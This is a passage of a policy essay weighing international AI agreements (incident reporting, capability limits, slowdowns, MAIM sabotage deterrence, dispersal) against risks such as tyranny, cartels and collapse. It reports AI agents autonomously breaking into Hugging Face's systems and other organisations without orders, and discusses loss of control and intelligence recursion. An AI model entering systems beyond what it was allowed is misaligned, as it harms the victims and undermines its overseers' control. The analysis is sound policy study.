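Suppose countries had agreed that a developer must notify affected parties anywhere in the world within 24 hours of learning that its agents had entered their systems. The rule would have made little difference to Hugging Face. OpenAI says it discovered only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and it disclosed this the next day.

A rule requiring developers to search their own records within 48 hours of an announcement like Hugging Face's on 16 July would have helped more. Hugging Face might then have had an answer by 18 July, three days sooner than it did. Neither rule would have prevented the intrusion, which was over by then. In the wiki case, even the simple duty to notify could have brought disclosure forward by months, if OpenAI had obeyed it. A rule that applied only to companies would have missed the British case, because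 a government-funded body was running the test.

A few days' uncertainty matters more when the victim is a government. Officials who find an unknown AI agent in a health system have to consider whether a foreign state sent it, and during a crisis they might retaliate against the wrong state. The evidence may not show who sent the agent. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous system had carried out the intrusion, but not whose it was.

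Hugging Face also tried to analyze the attack with leading AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it turned to GLM, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Faster notification would not have prevented the safeguards from blocking it. GLM is an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The case supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that defenders need access to capable AI. Countries could also agree on a way to verify emergency responders, so that developers could quickly lift such safeguards for them.

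### Agreements that suit a slow world

Incident reporting is useful at any level of AI capability, and common tests could speed up adoption. If countries measured reliability in the same way, a hospital in one could rely on results from another instead of repeating the tests. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that domestic rules can also speed up adoption, citing the rapid growth in registered drones after American regulators set clear requirements in 2016. Governments also need a way to ask each other quickly whether an unidentified agent is theirs, and the United States and China could use the incident channel they announced in September 2026 for this.

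Limits on AI capability are poorly suited to this scenario. If AI has stopped improving, a limit above its current level would restrain nobody, and a limit below that level would require withdrawing systems people already use. More countries and companies would also have to comply each year as the laggards caught up. If AI is still improving but its effects come slowly, a limit would restrain developers, but governments would usually have time to deal with problems as they appeared.

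In this scenario, a joint pause might not sacrifice much, because slow adoption is already holding back most of the benefits. But it wouldn't reduce risk much either, because pausing the training of new models would leave existing ones running, including those behind the 2026 incidents. As in the easy world of the earlier worked example, an agreement that removes very little risk is worthwhile only if it also gives up very little benefit. Incident reporting can meet that condition more easily than a pause.

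### Would ordinary cooperation be enough?

A skeptic could reply that none of this needs a special agreement on AI. National cybersecurity teams already warn each other about attacks, police forces cooperate across borders, and regulators recall dangerous products. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and didn't need an AI treaty to do so. Many security professionals blame the incidents on companies that neglected basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan largely agree, but add that controlling more capable agents is still an unsolved problem.

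The skeptic is probably right that countries don't need a new institution, but the existing ones have gaps. Police look for a culprit, and no person seems to have ordered this intrusion. Product-safety rules mostly cover what companies sell, but one of the models involved at Hugging Face was an internal prototype. Often only the developer can say which model was responsible and whether other copies are doing the same thing elsewhere. Governments could fill these gaps through existing bodies by agreeing that developers must report incidents from internal tests and by naming officials who can demand answers from them. That would still be international coordination, though much weaker than Wood wants.

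National law could solve part of the problem. The United States could require American developers, including OpenAI, to notify victims anywhere in the world. But the law wouldn't cover developers in other countries, and foreign governments would have to trust the U.S. government to enforce it against its own leading companies.

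## The harm coordination itself can do

In the worked example, countries keep their agreements and coordination adds no danger of its own. Critics reject both assumptions. Besides the lives lost to delay, they fear an agreement could lead to a tyranny nobody can overthrow, protect the companies now in the lead, or hold back only the parties that obey it. It might also collapse at a bad moment or long outlast the need for it.

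### Lasting tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan set out the gravest of these fears in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He argues that the outside world is one of the main dangers to a totalitarian regime. Foreign armies can defeat it, as they defeated Nazi Germany, and foreign prosperity can make its officials lose faith, as happened in the Soviet Union. A totalitarian world government would face neither danger, so it might last far longer than any regime so far. Cutting a regime's chance of falling each year from 2% to 0.1% would raise its average lifespan from 50 years to 1,000.

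An agreement on AI could move towards world government without anyone intending it, because chips and training methods improve every year and enforcement has to reach further as they do. If the hardware needed to train a dangerous model halved every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years, and inspectors who now watch a few huge data centers would have to watch universities and small businesses. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a sympathetic account of a proposal for joint American and Chinese regulation of AI, concedes that stopping this trend entirely could take "authoritarian-seeming interventions". Ramez Naam, whose family lived under an Egyptian dictatorship, thinks the proposed controls on AI are themselves "a risk factor for totalitarianism". But he writes in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) that he would reconsider if he believed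 that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

Most agreements between states create nothing like a world government. Two countries that inspect each other's data centers remain rivals, with their own armies and courts, and each can still shelter the other's dissidents. Inspectors who can only report what they find cannot govern anyone. Caplan's argument is much stronger against a single body that controls the most advanced AI and can punish countries that refuse to join.

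Wood writes that societies with too little central power fall to warring tribes, crime families and corporations that act with impunity, while states with too much imprison their opponents and enrich their leaders. He thinks the healthiest societies combine a strong state with independent courts, media and opposition parties that can restrain it. That balance is harder to achieve internationally, because no electorate can vote out an international inspectorate. This difficulty is a good reason to leave enforcement to national governments where possible, as Wood mostly does.

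Refusing to coordinate doesn't remove the risk of tyranny either. A country that won an AI race and gained a decisive strategic advantage could become the world authority Caplan feared, without any negotiated limits on its power. According to Astral Codex Ten, an uncontrolled race would likely end in either oligarchy or extinction. Governments can also use AI against their own citizens without a treaty. Zuckerman (2026) reports in *Public Media vs. P(dystopia)* that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus considers AI-powered government surveillance a more pressing threat than many extinction scenarios.

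### How much added risk of tyranny is too much?

An invented example puts the two dangers on one scale. Suppose racing has a 20% chance of causing human extinction. An agreement would cut this to 10%, but it would add a probability *q* of lasting tyranny. Score a good future as 1, extinction as 0 and tyranny as *v*. Racing is then worth 0.8. Under the agreement, the chance of a good future is 0.9 − *q*, so the agreement is worth

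0.9 − *q* + *qv* = 0.9 − *q*(1 − *v*)

The two are equal when *q* = 0.1/(1 − *v*).

If tyranny is as bad as extinction, *v* = 0 and the gain disappears at *q* = 10%. If it is half as bad, *v* = 0.5 and the gain disappears at 20%. Some people consider lasting tyranny worse than extinction. If they set *v* at −1, the gain disappears at 5%.

These limits are too high if nobody knows how hard AI is to control. The agreement might cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points if AI is hard to control but by only one point if it is easy, while an oppressive authority could arise in either case. If there is a 30% chance that AI is hard to control, the expected cut is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7 points. The risk of an oppressive authority, *q*, then cancels the gain at 3.7% if such an authority is as bad as extinction, and at 7.4% if it is half as bad.

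However, *q* counts only the tyranny that the agreement adds. If a race has a 6% chance of ending in lasting tyranny and the agreement has a 9% chance, then *q* is 3%. An agreement that kept anyone from gaining a decisive advantage and gave nobody new powers could make *q* negative. The case for a particular agreement depends heavily on this comparison, and neither side of the debate has good figures for it.

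### A cartel of the leaders

A cartel is a group of rivals that agree to restrict competition, for example by limiting what they sell. A pact among AI companies to slow down could be a cartel even if they sincerely fear a disaster. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, smaller companies objected that it would preserve the leaders' advantage. David Bellamy works at a research institute, backed by the United Arab Emirates, that he estimates is six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), he says that after an industry-wide freeze, whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warns that shut-out rivals would have to sell themselves to the leaders or close. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI,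 alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow down.

Investors in startups were making similar complaints long before this. In 2024, Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer, Ramaswamy, accused the big technology companies of seeking licensing rules that would largely cut out competitors. In *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), Andreessen and Horowitz called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups. In *Ben Horowitz* (2026), Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini discuss Horowitz's case that open models, which anyone can download and run, are critical for security, innovation and competition. His firm invests in startups, so he has an interest in the outcome too. But Joe Lonsdale, who has invested in Anthropic, one of the leading companies, also says the safety rules the company supports could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026).

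The writer Cory Doctorow, a longtime opponent of technology monopolies, distrusts the leading companies for a different reason. In Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, he calls worry about AI becoming intelligent "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy". If he is right, slowing down does little for safety and may mainly protect the leading companies. But showing who profits doesn't establish that he is right. *Doctorow's reverse centaur belongs inside AI safety*, a review of his June 2026 book, finds him strongest on who controls present-day AI and weakest when he treats that analysis as evidence that catastrophic risk is imaginary.

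Fudenberg and Koh cite Horowitz and Doctorow as critics of government intervention, but their model, as written, can't test the objection. It has no new entrants or customers, and it assumes that a firm gains more from its own progress (*α*) than it loses from its rival's (*β*), so two firms that advance together both profit. Without danger, they would never want to slow down. A small change to the model produces the cartel that critics fear. If *α* is 0.2 and *β* is 0.3, each firm loses more from its rival's progress than it gains from its own. With no danger, a discount rate of 0.2 and *g* = 0.5, racing is then worth 3.3 times a firm's current profit, pacing 4 times and stopping 5 times. Companies in that position would welcome a slowdown even if AI were perfectly safe. Whether real AI companies are in that position is an empirical question, but the high cost of training new models makes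 it more likely.

Much depends on whether the agreement imposes a freeze or a ceiling. A freeze stops every developer where it is, so Bellamy's institute would stay six months behind. A ceiling only stops developers from going beyond a certain capability. If it were set at the leaders' current level, the institute could catch up in about six months at its present speed. The followers in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy do much the same, racing to catch up while the leader waits. The leading labs would still have some advantages under a ceiling. Nick Frosst of the Canadian company Cohere points out that they also have the most computing power, capital and distribution.

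Astral Codex Ten argues that China might accept an international ceiling partly because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. Americans who want to stay ahead would see that as a reason to refuse. Smaller countries might also regard a deal between the United States and China as a cartel. In the proposal Astral Codex Ten describes, they would become "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and in return get access to the AI and a share of the wealth.

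David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, proposes something simpler, that the companies slow down by themselves. He writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have a duopoly on the most advanced AI and should "stop pretending" that they need permission or a suspension of antitrust law (quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026). Anthropic has done a little of this. Amodei says it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks (reported in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, 2026). But if each company fears that the other will press ahead, they need to talk, and the consumers' lawsuit suggests that the legal risk of doing so is real. Officials could run the talks and publish the terms, so that competitors can object. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an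 antitrust exemption a ruse, but it also proposes a way to hold safety talks.

Critics also doubt the independence of the evaluators who would check AI companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* alleges that the evaluator METR has funding and family ties to Anthropic's leadership, and reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Governments could address this concern by choosing the evaluators themselves and paying them from a levy on all developers.

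Open models present a harder conflict. According to Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, 35 companies, including Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz, signed a letter in July 2026 urging Washington not to over-restrict open models. Restricting these models would remove some of the leading companies' cheapest competition, but a capability limit that exempted them would achieve little, since anyone could download a model that companies were forbidden to sell. Any agreement to limit capabilities must either restrict open models or exempt them, though a limit that applied only to clearly dangerous models would leave most open ones unrestricted.

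### Unequal restraint

An agreement may slow only the countries that obey it. A country with a free press and independent courts would find it hard to hide an AI project, while a dictatorship might manage it. If it did, the country that complied would lose its lead.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that races in secret keeps the lead it gains, so even brief cheating can be profitable. With the earlier values (*g* = 0.5, *α* = 0.3 and *β* = 0.2), after a year of secret racing the cheater earns about 16% more than if the two firms had stayed level, and the honest firm about 10% less, until a disaster occurs. A government has more than profit to lose if the lead gives its rival a military advantage.

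But cheating in secret is usually slower than racing openly. Suppose two countries would each advance ten steps a year in a race, and they agree to advance only four. One secretly advances five. After five years, the cheater has taken 25 steps and the honest country 20. In a race, both would have taken 50. The honest country is five steps behind instead of level, but the most advanced AI is half as far along as it would have been. The agreement was still worth having if the extra time made AI safer and a five-step lead isn't decisive, but it was a mistake if that lead lets the cheater dominate.

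The outcome therefore depends on how large a secret project can become before anyone finds it. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a country would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage with the rest. Both estimates come from people who favor such an agreement, and a better way to train models on few chips could shorten that time considerably.

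Countries that never sign raise a similar problem. Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement, and Trump has said that only China is happy about fears of AI going rogue. This is a strong objection to an American slowdown that China doesn't match, but a weaker one to coordination, since an agreement could bind both countries. NPR reports that Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, has pushed for a negotiated freeze with China. If China refused, the United States could still decline to slow down.

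### Collapse

Arms control agreements often end before the danger does. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia's war in Ukraine strained them and New START expired in 2026. It adds that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

A failed pause on AI could be worse than a failed arms treaty if companies keep buying chips and improving their methods during the pause. Suppose the supply of chips doubles every year, and better methods also double what each chip can do. After a five-year pause, developers would have 32 times as many chips, each doing 32 times as much, for about 1,000 times the effective computing power. If the agreement then collapsed, they might make five years' worth of progress in one year.

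Safety researchers would have only that one year to study the new systems as they appeared, but they would also have had the five years of the pause to work on the old models. Let *w* be the value of a year of safety work on the old models, relative to a year's work on models that keep improving. By the time AI reaches the level it would have reached without a pause, researchers have done 5*w* + 1 years' worth of work instead of 5. The failed pause therefore helps if *w* is above 0.8 and does harm if it is below. Bostrom expects safety work to be most productive once researchers can study AGI itself. If he is right, *w* may well be below 0.8 for a pause that begins too early.

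Countries can reduce the stockpile by limiting chip production or by letting capabilities rise slowly. If the agreement in the example had permitted progress at half the usual rate, developers would have had about 32 times as much unused computing power after five years, instead of 1,000 times. Countries can also plan for the agreement's end. A treaty could require a year's notice of withdrawal, for instance, although a government that expected war might ignore that requirement.

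### Entrenchment

Some agreements last too long. Governments write rules for the dangers they fear at the time, and the rules can stay in force after those fears prove mistaken. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* warns that fear can lead democracies to adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms, and that people often see the damage only when the fear has faded. People who benefit from the rules also have a reason to defend them. An evaluator with a billion-dollar contract has a reason to argue that evaluations are still necessary, and a company protected from competition by the rules will probably agree.

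Wood wants an agreement that is "agile rather than static", so that countries can revise it as they learn. But he also wants unanimity among the jurisdictions with the most powerful AI developers, to stop the agreement from unravelling. These aims conflict. Suppose a rule has become useless, and each of ten countries independently has a 90% chance of voting to repeal it. If repeal requires unanimity, the chance that it passes is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

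An expiry date reverses the problem. If the rule lapses unless all ten countries renew it, and each has a 90% chance of voting for renewal, then a rule that nearly everyone still wants has only a 35% chance of surviving. The expiry date protects against entrenchment but makes collapse more likely. If eight votes out of ten were enough, the chance would be about 93% in either case. But countries would have to accept being outvoted, which the United States and China are unlikely to do on national security.

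### Which agreements carry which harms

The five forms of coordination differ greatly in how much of each harm they are likely to cause. The ratings below are rough judgments based on the mechanisms above, and the details of an agreement could change them.

| | Tyranny | Cartel | Unequal restraint | Collapse | Entrenchment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Incident channel** | Almost none | Almost none | Low | Almost none | Almost none |
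| **Shared tests and standards** | Almost none | Moderate | Low | Low | Moderate |
| **Agreed limits** | Low to moderate | Low to high | Moderate to high | Moderate | Moderate |
| **Verified slowdown** | Moderate | High | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| **Joint project** | High | High | Low to moderate | High | High |

Expensive shared tests protect large companies. A $10 million test takes 0.1% of annual revenue from a company that earns $10 billion a year, but half from a startup that earns $20 million. The entry for agreed limits covers a wide range because it includes both keeping AI away from nuclear launch, which affects no company's market position, and banning the training of models above a certain size. A verified slowdown is rated lower for unequal restraint than some unverified limits because inspections make cheating harder.

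A joint project leaves less room for some countries to hold back more than others if it replaces the separate national efforts, but it would put the most advanced AI under one authority. Its collapse could also be especially dangerous, because the partners would leave with the same knowledge and start racing from nearly the same position. Armstrong and colleagues found that close races are the riskiest when everyone can see how capable the others are.

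An incident channel does not give anyone authority over others or stop companies from competing. Its collapse would not release a stockpile of unused capability. Its main weakness is that a country that reports accidents honestly may look more careless than one that hides them. This is a good reason for governments to keep some reports confidential among themselves.

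## The alternatives: racing to win, deterrence and dispersal

An agreement with serious faults could still be the best choice available, so its critics need to say what countries should do instead. Countries can try to build advanced AI before their rivals do. They can threaten to sabotage any rival that comes too close to superintelligence. Or they can let advanced AI spread so widely that nobody can use it to dominate others, and invest in defenses against misuse.

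### Racing to win

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024), which reportedly influenced American policymakers. He wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage", that China was still in contention, and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". A year later the Trump administration's AI Action Plan put "Winning the Race" in its title and called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote both documents and reconstruct the argument behind them. It has four assumptions:

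1. AGI, or something about as powerful, is technically feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while its rivals don't gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage.
4. Some rival is already racing, or is likely to.

A country that accepts this argument should avoid rules that slow its own developers and should try to slow its rivals.

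The assumptions behind racing to win fit one kind of world much better than the others. If AI progress stalls, AGI isn't feasible soon. If AI is hard to control, the country that builds it first may not control anything. But if AI improves fast, stays under its owner's control and turns a small lead into a decisive one, a country that holds back while its rival races could lose its independence. In that world the argument for racing is serious, though it rests only on national interest. Showing that racing is best for the world would also require showing that the likely winner would treat everyone else better than its rivals would.

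### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out their disagreement with this argument in four payoff tables, in which two countries each either race or hold back. Both countries face the same payoffs, so a single row can represent each table:

| | Both hold back | Racing alone | Both race | Holding back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The case for racing** | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
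| **Counting the risks of a race** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **Doubting that a lead is decisive** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Counting the gains from cooperation** | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Those who favor racing see the game as a prisoner's dilemma. Counting the risks of a race lowers the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, which gives both countries more to lose. But the payoffs then match those in the earlier example of a prisoner's dilemma, so each country still does better by racing.

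Doubts about whether a lead would be decisive then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. If the rival holds back, a country gets 3 whether or not it races. If the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. It should therefore still race unless it is certain that its rival won't.

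They then raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, reasoning that cooperation would reduce the risks from AI and might also make war less likely. Each country now does best by matching the other, as in a stag hunt. If *q* is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected value of restraint is 5*q* and that of racing is 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*. Restraint is therefore the better choice when *q* is above one third.

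Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against putting much weight on the numbers beyond their order, but the one-third figure depends on their exact values. An optimist who thinks AI is easy to control might keep the value of a mutual race at 2, because she doesn't expect the accidents that lowered it. Someone who expects AI to improve itself rapidly might keep the value of racing alone at 4. Restoring either number raises the required probability to one half, and restoring both raises it to two thirds. The game is still a stag hunt in each case, though restraint takes more trust.

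The argument fails without the increase from 3 to 5, which an optimist has good reason to reject. If AI is safe, cooperation removes little risk and may delay useful technology. She might accept a smaller increase, because countries could still fight over safe AI. But if racing alone is worth 4 to her, she would hold back only if mutual restraint were worth more than 4. The figure of 5 also depends on rivals being able to reach an agreement that works, which is much of what skeptics doubt.

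A pessimist could object that the tables overstate the value of racing. The risks lower the value of a mutual race but not the value of racing alone, although a country that races alone can also lose control of its AI. If racing alone were worth 2, restraint would be worthwhile at a probability of one half even without any gain from cooperation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also mention that extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. If a mutual race is therefore worth −1, less than the 0 a country gets by holding back alone, and the other numbers in the last row stay the same, holding back is best whatever the rival does. A country that believed this wouldn't need an agreement to stop.

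### Would a lead be decisive?

The dispute over racing alone is largely about how far ahead the winner would get. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, expect the lead to grow quickly once AI systems do AI research without people, a process they call an "intelligence recursion". They think a country that started one could leave its rivals far behind and then invent weapons faster than anyone could respond, possibly including weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence.

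Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in capability would be enough. A country might need a large lead, such as AI at level 30 when its rivals are at level 15, and they see several obstacles to getting that far ahead. Military strength may still depend on large numbers of drones and other weapons, which factories have to build. Followers can train their models on the outputs of the leader's model, and spies can steal the model itself. Most observers put AI companies' cybersecurity at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 means withstanding a capable state's highest-priority operations.

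Suppose, for illustration, that AI normally advances one level a month, the leader is three months ahead, and a recursion makes research five times as fast. When the rival begins its own recursion three months after the leader, the leader is 15 levels ahead, which is just enough to be decisive. But if the rival steals the leader's latest model after two months, and has the computing power to use it, the leader has never been more than 11 levels ahead. Whether a three-month lead is decisive therefore depends on the leader's security as much as on the speed of its research.

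Even a successful recursion might not give the leader an advantage, because faster and less supervised development makes loss of control more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja agree about that danger. An advocate of racing has to expect AI research both to become extremely fast and to stay under control, which is less likely than either by itself. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic makes extreme speed more plausible than it was in 2025, but it is little evidence that the research would stay under control.

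### Is the rival racing?

In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw few signs of a race to AGI between governments. States were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and companies were publishing the weights of many top models. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no sign in public rhetoric or the available evidence on investment that China was pursuing such a race.

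This evidence refutes the claim that China was certainly racing, but advocates of racing don't need that claim. They can argue that China is likely to race later or has a program nobody has detected. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race between the leading powers will intensify as AGI gets closer. Publishing weights isn't proof of restraint either, because it may also suit a country that is behind and wants to weaken the leader's business.

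Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's better point is that a country's own behavior affects what its rival does. An American race could persuade China that it has to race too, creating the situation that was supposed to justify the American race. This influence can make restraint the better choice even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the second row of the table, if the rival holds back with probability *a* when you hold back and probability *b* when you race, restraint is worth 3*a* and racing is worth 4*b* + (1 − *b*) = 1 + 3*b*. Restraint is therefore better if *a* exceeds *b* by more than 1/3, as it would if your restraint raised the chance of the rival's restraint from 20% to 60%.

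One country's restraint has to actually influence the other's, for the reason Jeffrey's examples illustrated. Two countries might both hold back because the same accident frightened them, without either affecting the other. A rival also has to see the restraint before it can respond to it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they consider that case unrealistic.

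### Threatening sabotage

In March 2025, Hendrycks proposed a different response to a racing rival, with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. They expected that any great power would threaten to disable a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn a lead into permanent superiority, and that the rival would make the same threat in return. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

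A state would start with small measures and escalate only if those failed. It might secretly degrade a training run, then openly attack a data center's computers, and as a last resort bomb the building. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are easy targets because advanced training takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to hide underground, most laboratories have lax security, and chip supply chains are fragile. They most want to deter the intelligence recursion.

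Despite its name, MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in that a state would strike before its rival's project succeeds, whereas a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They add that the threat of sabotage can deter even if nobody could prove who carried it out.

Deterrence has one advantage over an agreement to slow down, which is that the two sides needn't fear the same thing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that a state might sabotage a rival because it expects the rival either to dominate it or to lose control of its AI. A government that dismisses the danger of losing control would refuse a treaty based on that danger, but it would still have to consider that a rival might bomb its data centers.

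#### Whether the threat would deter anyone

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the threat of attack "just isn't credible" because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state loses its program whether it halts voluntarily or is attacked, so it may as well continue.

A numerical example illustrates their second point. Suppose a successful bid for superintelligence is worth 10 to a state, halting is worth 0, and sabotage defeats four bids out of five. If a failed bid leaves the state no worse off than halting, trying is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average, so the threat of sabotage doesn't deter it. To cancel that gain, each failed bid would have to leave the state 2.5 worse off than halting. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined state would have to spend heavily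 on protecting its project, which would leave less for research, and that the attempt would reveal its intentions. Together with the wasted data centers, those losses might add up to 2.5. If they don't, the other side has to threaten something worse than sabotage, which makes war more likely.

#### Escalation and misjudgment

Cyberattacks and covert sabotage may stop working. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect state-backed AI projects to improve their security, perhaps by using AI to find and fix their own weaknesses. If these methods fail, states would have only missiles left, and one might bomb a data center because it mistakenly believes its rival is training a dangerous model there.

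AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will find each other's progress harder to observe than the proposal assumes. If real bids are rare, even good intelligence will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a rival makes a bid in 2% of years, and an agency detects 90% of the bids but also raises an alarm in 5% of the other years. Over a thousand years, the agency would raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so about 27% of its alarms would be genuine. A state that attacked at every alarm would usually attack a project that posed no such threat.

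The victim can also make mistakes. Training runs fail for ordinary reasons, and AI agents have already broken into outside companies without orders. A government that has learned to expect sabotage might blame a rival for either. Sabotage may deter even when the victim can't tell who did it, but a victim that blames the wrong country could still start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of these dangers come from superintelligence itself. They argue that states will spy on rivals and prepare attacks anyway, so it is safer for states to explain in advance what they would consider intolerable. This is persuasive if states would attack without such a doctrine, but if they would otherwise have hesitated, making sabotage an accepted response could create new dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether deterrence or a race is more likely to end in nuclear war, and nobody else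 seems to have good evidence either.

The two sides also disagree about warning time. David Abecassis, another critic, worries that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could react. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have it taking months to years. They also think the threshold for an attack can stay somewhat vague, as it does for cyberattacks on the American power grid, as long as governments keep talking about what they would do.

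#### Improving algorithms

Deterrence depends on having a large target to attack. As algorithms and chips improve, and as developers learn to spread training over many sites, they will eventually be able to advance AI without huge data centers. This also makes compliance with a treaty harder to inspect, as the previous section explained, but inspectors can ask for access and saboteurs can't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that deterrence could slow AI for a while but not stop it permanently. Hendrycks and Khoja seem to accept this, since they hope only to hold off a destabilizing bid for some years, until states can establish an arrangement they can verify.

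Deterrence prevents one country from dominating the others. But if AI turns out to be easy to control, the resulting delay is a loss, because it would block a superintelligence that would have been safe and useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that a long standoff might also make AI less safe, because each side would want systems that seek power over the other. They admit that states would probably train such systems anyway.

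#### How much coordination deterrence needs

In its simplest form, MAIM requires no agreement, and Hendrycks and Khoja say it needs no new treaty. But the measures they recommend to make it stable include transparency, talks about which activities would provoke an attack, and eventually verification. They also want states to avoid protecting their AI projects in ways a rival could see as a serious escalation. Each side would therefore have to leave its most valuable data centers somewhat exposed and trust the other to do the same.

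Deterrence is at least tacit coordination, and it becomes coordination in the ordinary sense once the parties inspect each other's data centers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* similarly finds that such a regime would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could disrupt it. Remaining open to disruption is also risky, since weak defenses against a rival state may let in thieves who want the model.

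Hendrycks and Khoja regard deterrence as a route to agreement, because wary states won't promise to halt development unless they can detect and stop a violation. On their view, the threat of sabotage would enforce a treaty as courts enforce domestic contracts. This is plausible, though a state that has just been sabotaged may be unwilling to negotiate. The comparison with contracts also counts against proposing deterrence as a way to avoid coordinating, and deterrence without coordination is the version most likely to go wrong.

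In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford identifies the proposal's first premise as that superintelligence leads to world domination. Advocates of racing start from the same premise. If it is false, the case for racing and the case for bombing those who race are both weaker.

### Dispersal and defense

Advocates of dispersal would rather prevent anyone from getting so far ahead. If many companies and countries have AI of similar ability, none of them can easily dominate the others, and other systems can expose one that is dishonest or faulty. Open models help because they are available to people no leading company would choose to serve. Hugging Face needed an open model to analyze the attack on its systems.

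Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, combined this idea with a program of investment in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants to speed up technologies that favor defense over attack, such as air filters and vaccines against pandemics, software that is much harder to hack, and tools that help people judge claims online. He calls this "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive or decentralized. He argues that people who can protect themselves have less need of a powerful authority to protect them. This directly addresses the fear of lasting tyranny, which neither a race nor a joint international project addresses well.

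Recent defenders include Ramez Naam, who argues for "plural AI", and Ben Horowitz, who thinks open models improve security. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for resilience supports the defensive half of the program. Dispersal could also weaken the motive for racing, since a country gains little by being first if everyone else soon has something nearly as good. In the payoff tables, this would lower the value of racing alone.

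#### When attack is much cheaper

The main objection is that defenders may not be able to keep up in some fields. Suppose a million people can use a model that helps make a biological weapon, and one in a million of them attempts an attack each year. That is one attempt a year, so if defenses stop 99% of attempts, the chance of a successful attack is about 1% a year. If a hundred million people can use the model, there are about 100 attempts a year, and the chance of at least one success rises to about 63%. To get back to 1%, defenders would have to stop 99.99% of attempts.

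Society can defend itself even if attack is a little cheaper than defense, because it has far more money than terrorists do. If the world spends $100 billion a year on defense and an attacker has $10 million, defense can be 10,000 times as expensive as attack before the attacker has the upper hand. The ratio probably differs a lot between fields. A software company can send a fix to every customer within hours, although some will be slow to install it, whereas a vaccine has to reach billions of people one at a time while the virus spreads.

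Defenders also need to have a capability before attackers do. A developer can arrange this by giving it first to hospitals, software companies and others who need to prepare, whereas publishing the weights gives it to everyone at once. Early access is hard to maintain if a competitor can publish a similar model a week later, so even a policy of wide dispersal may need some agreement about timing.

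#### Dispersal if AI is hard to control

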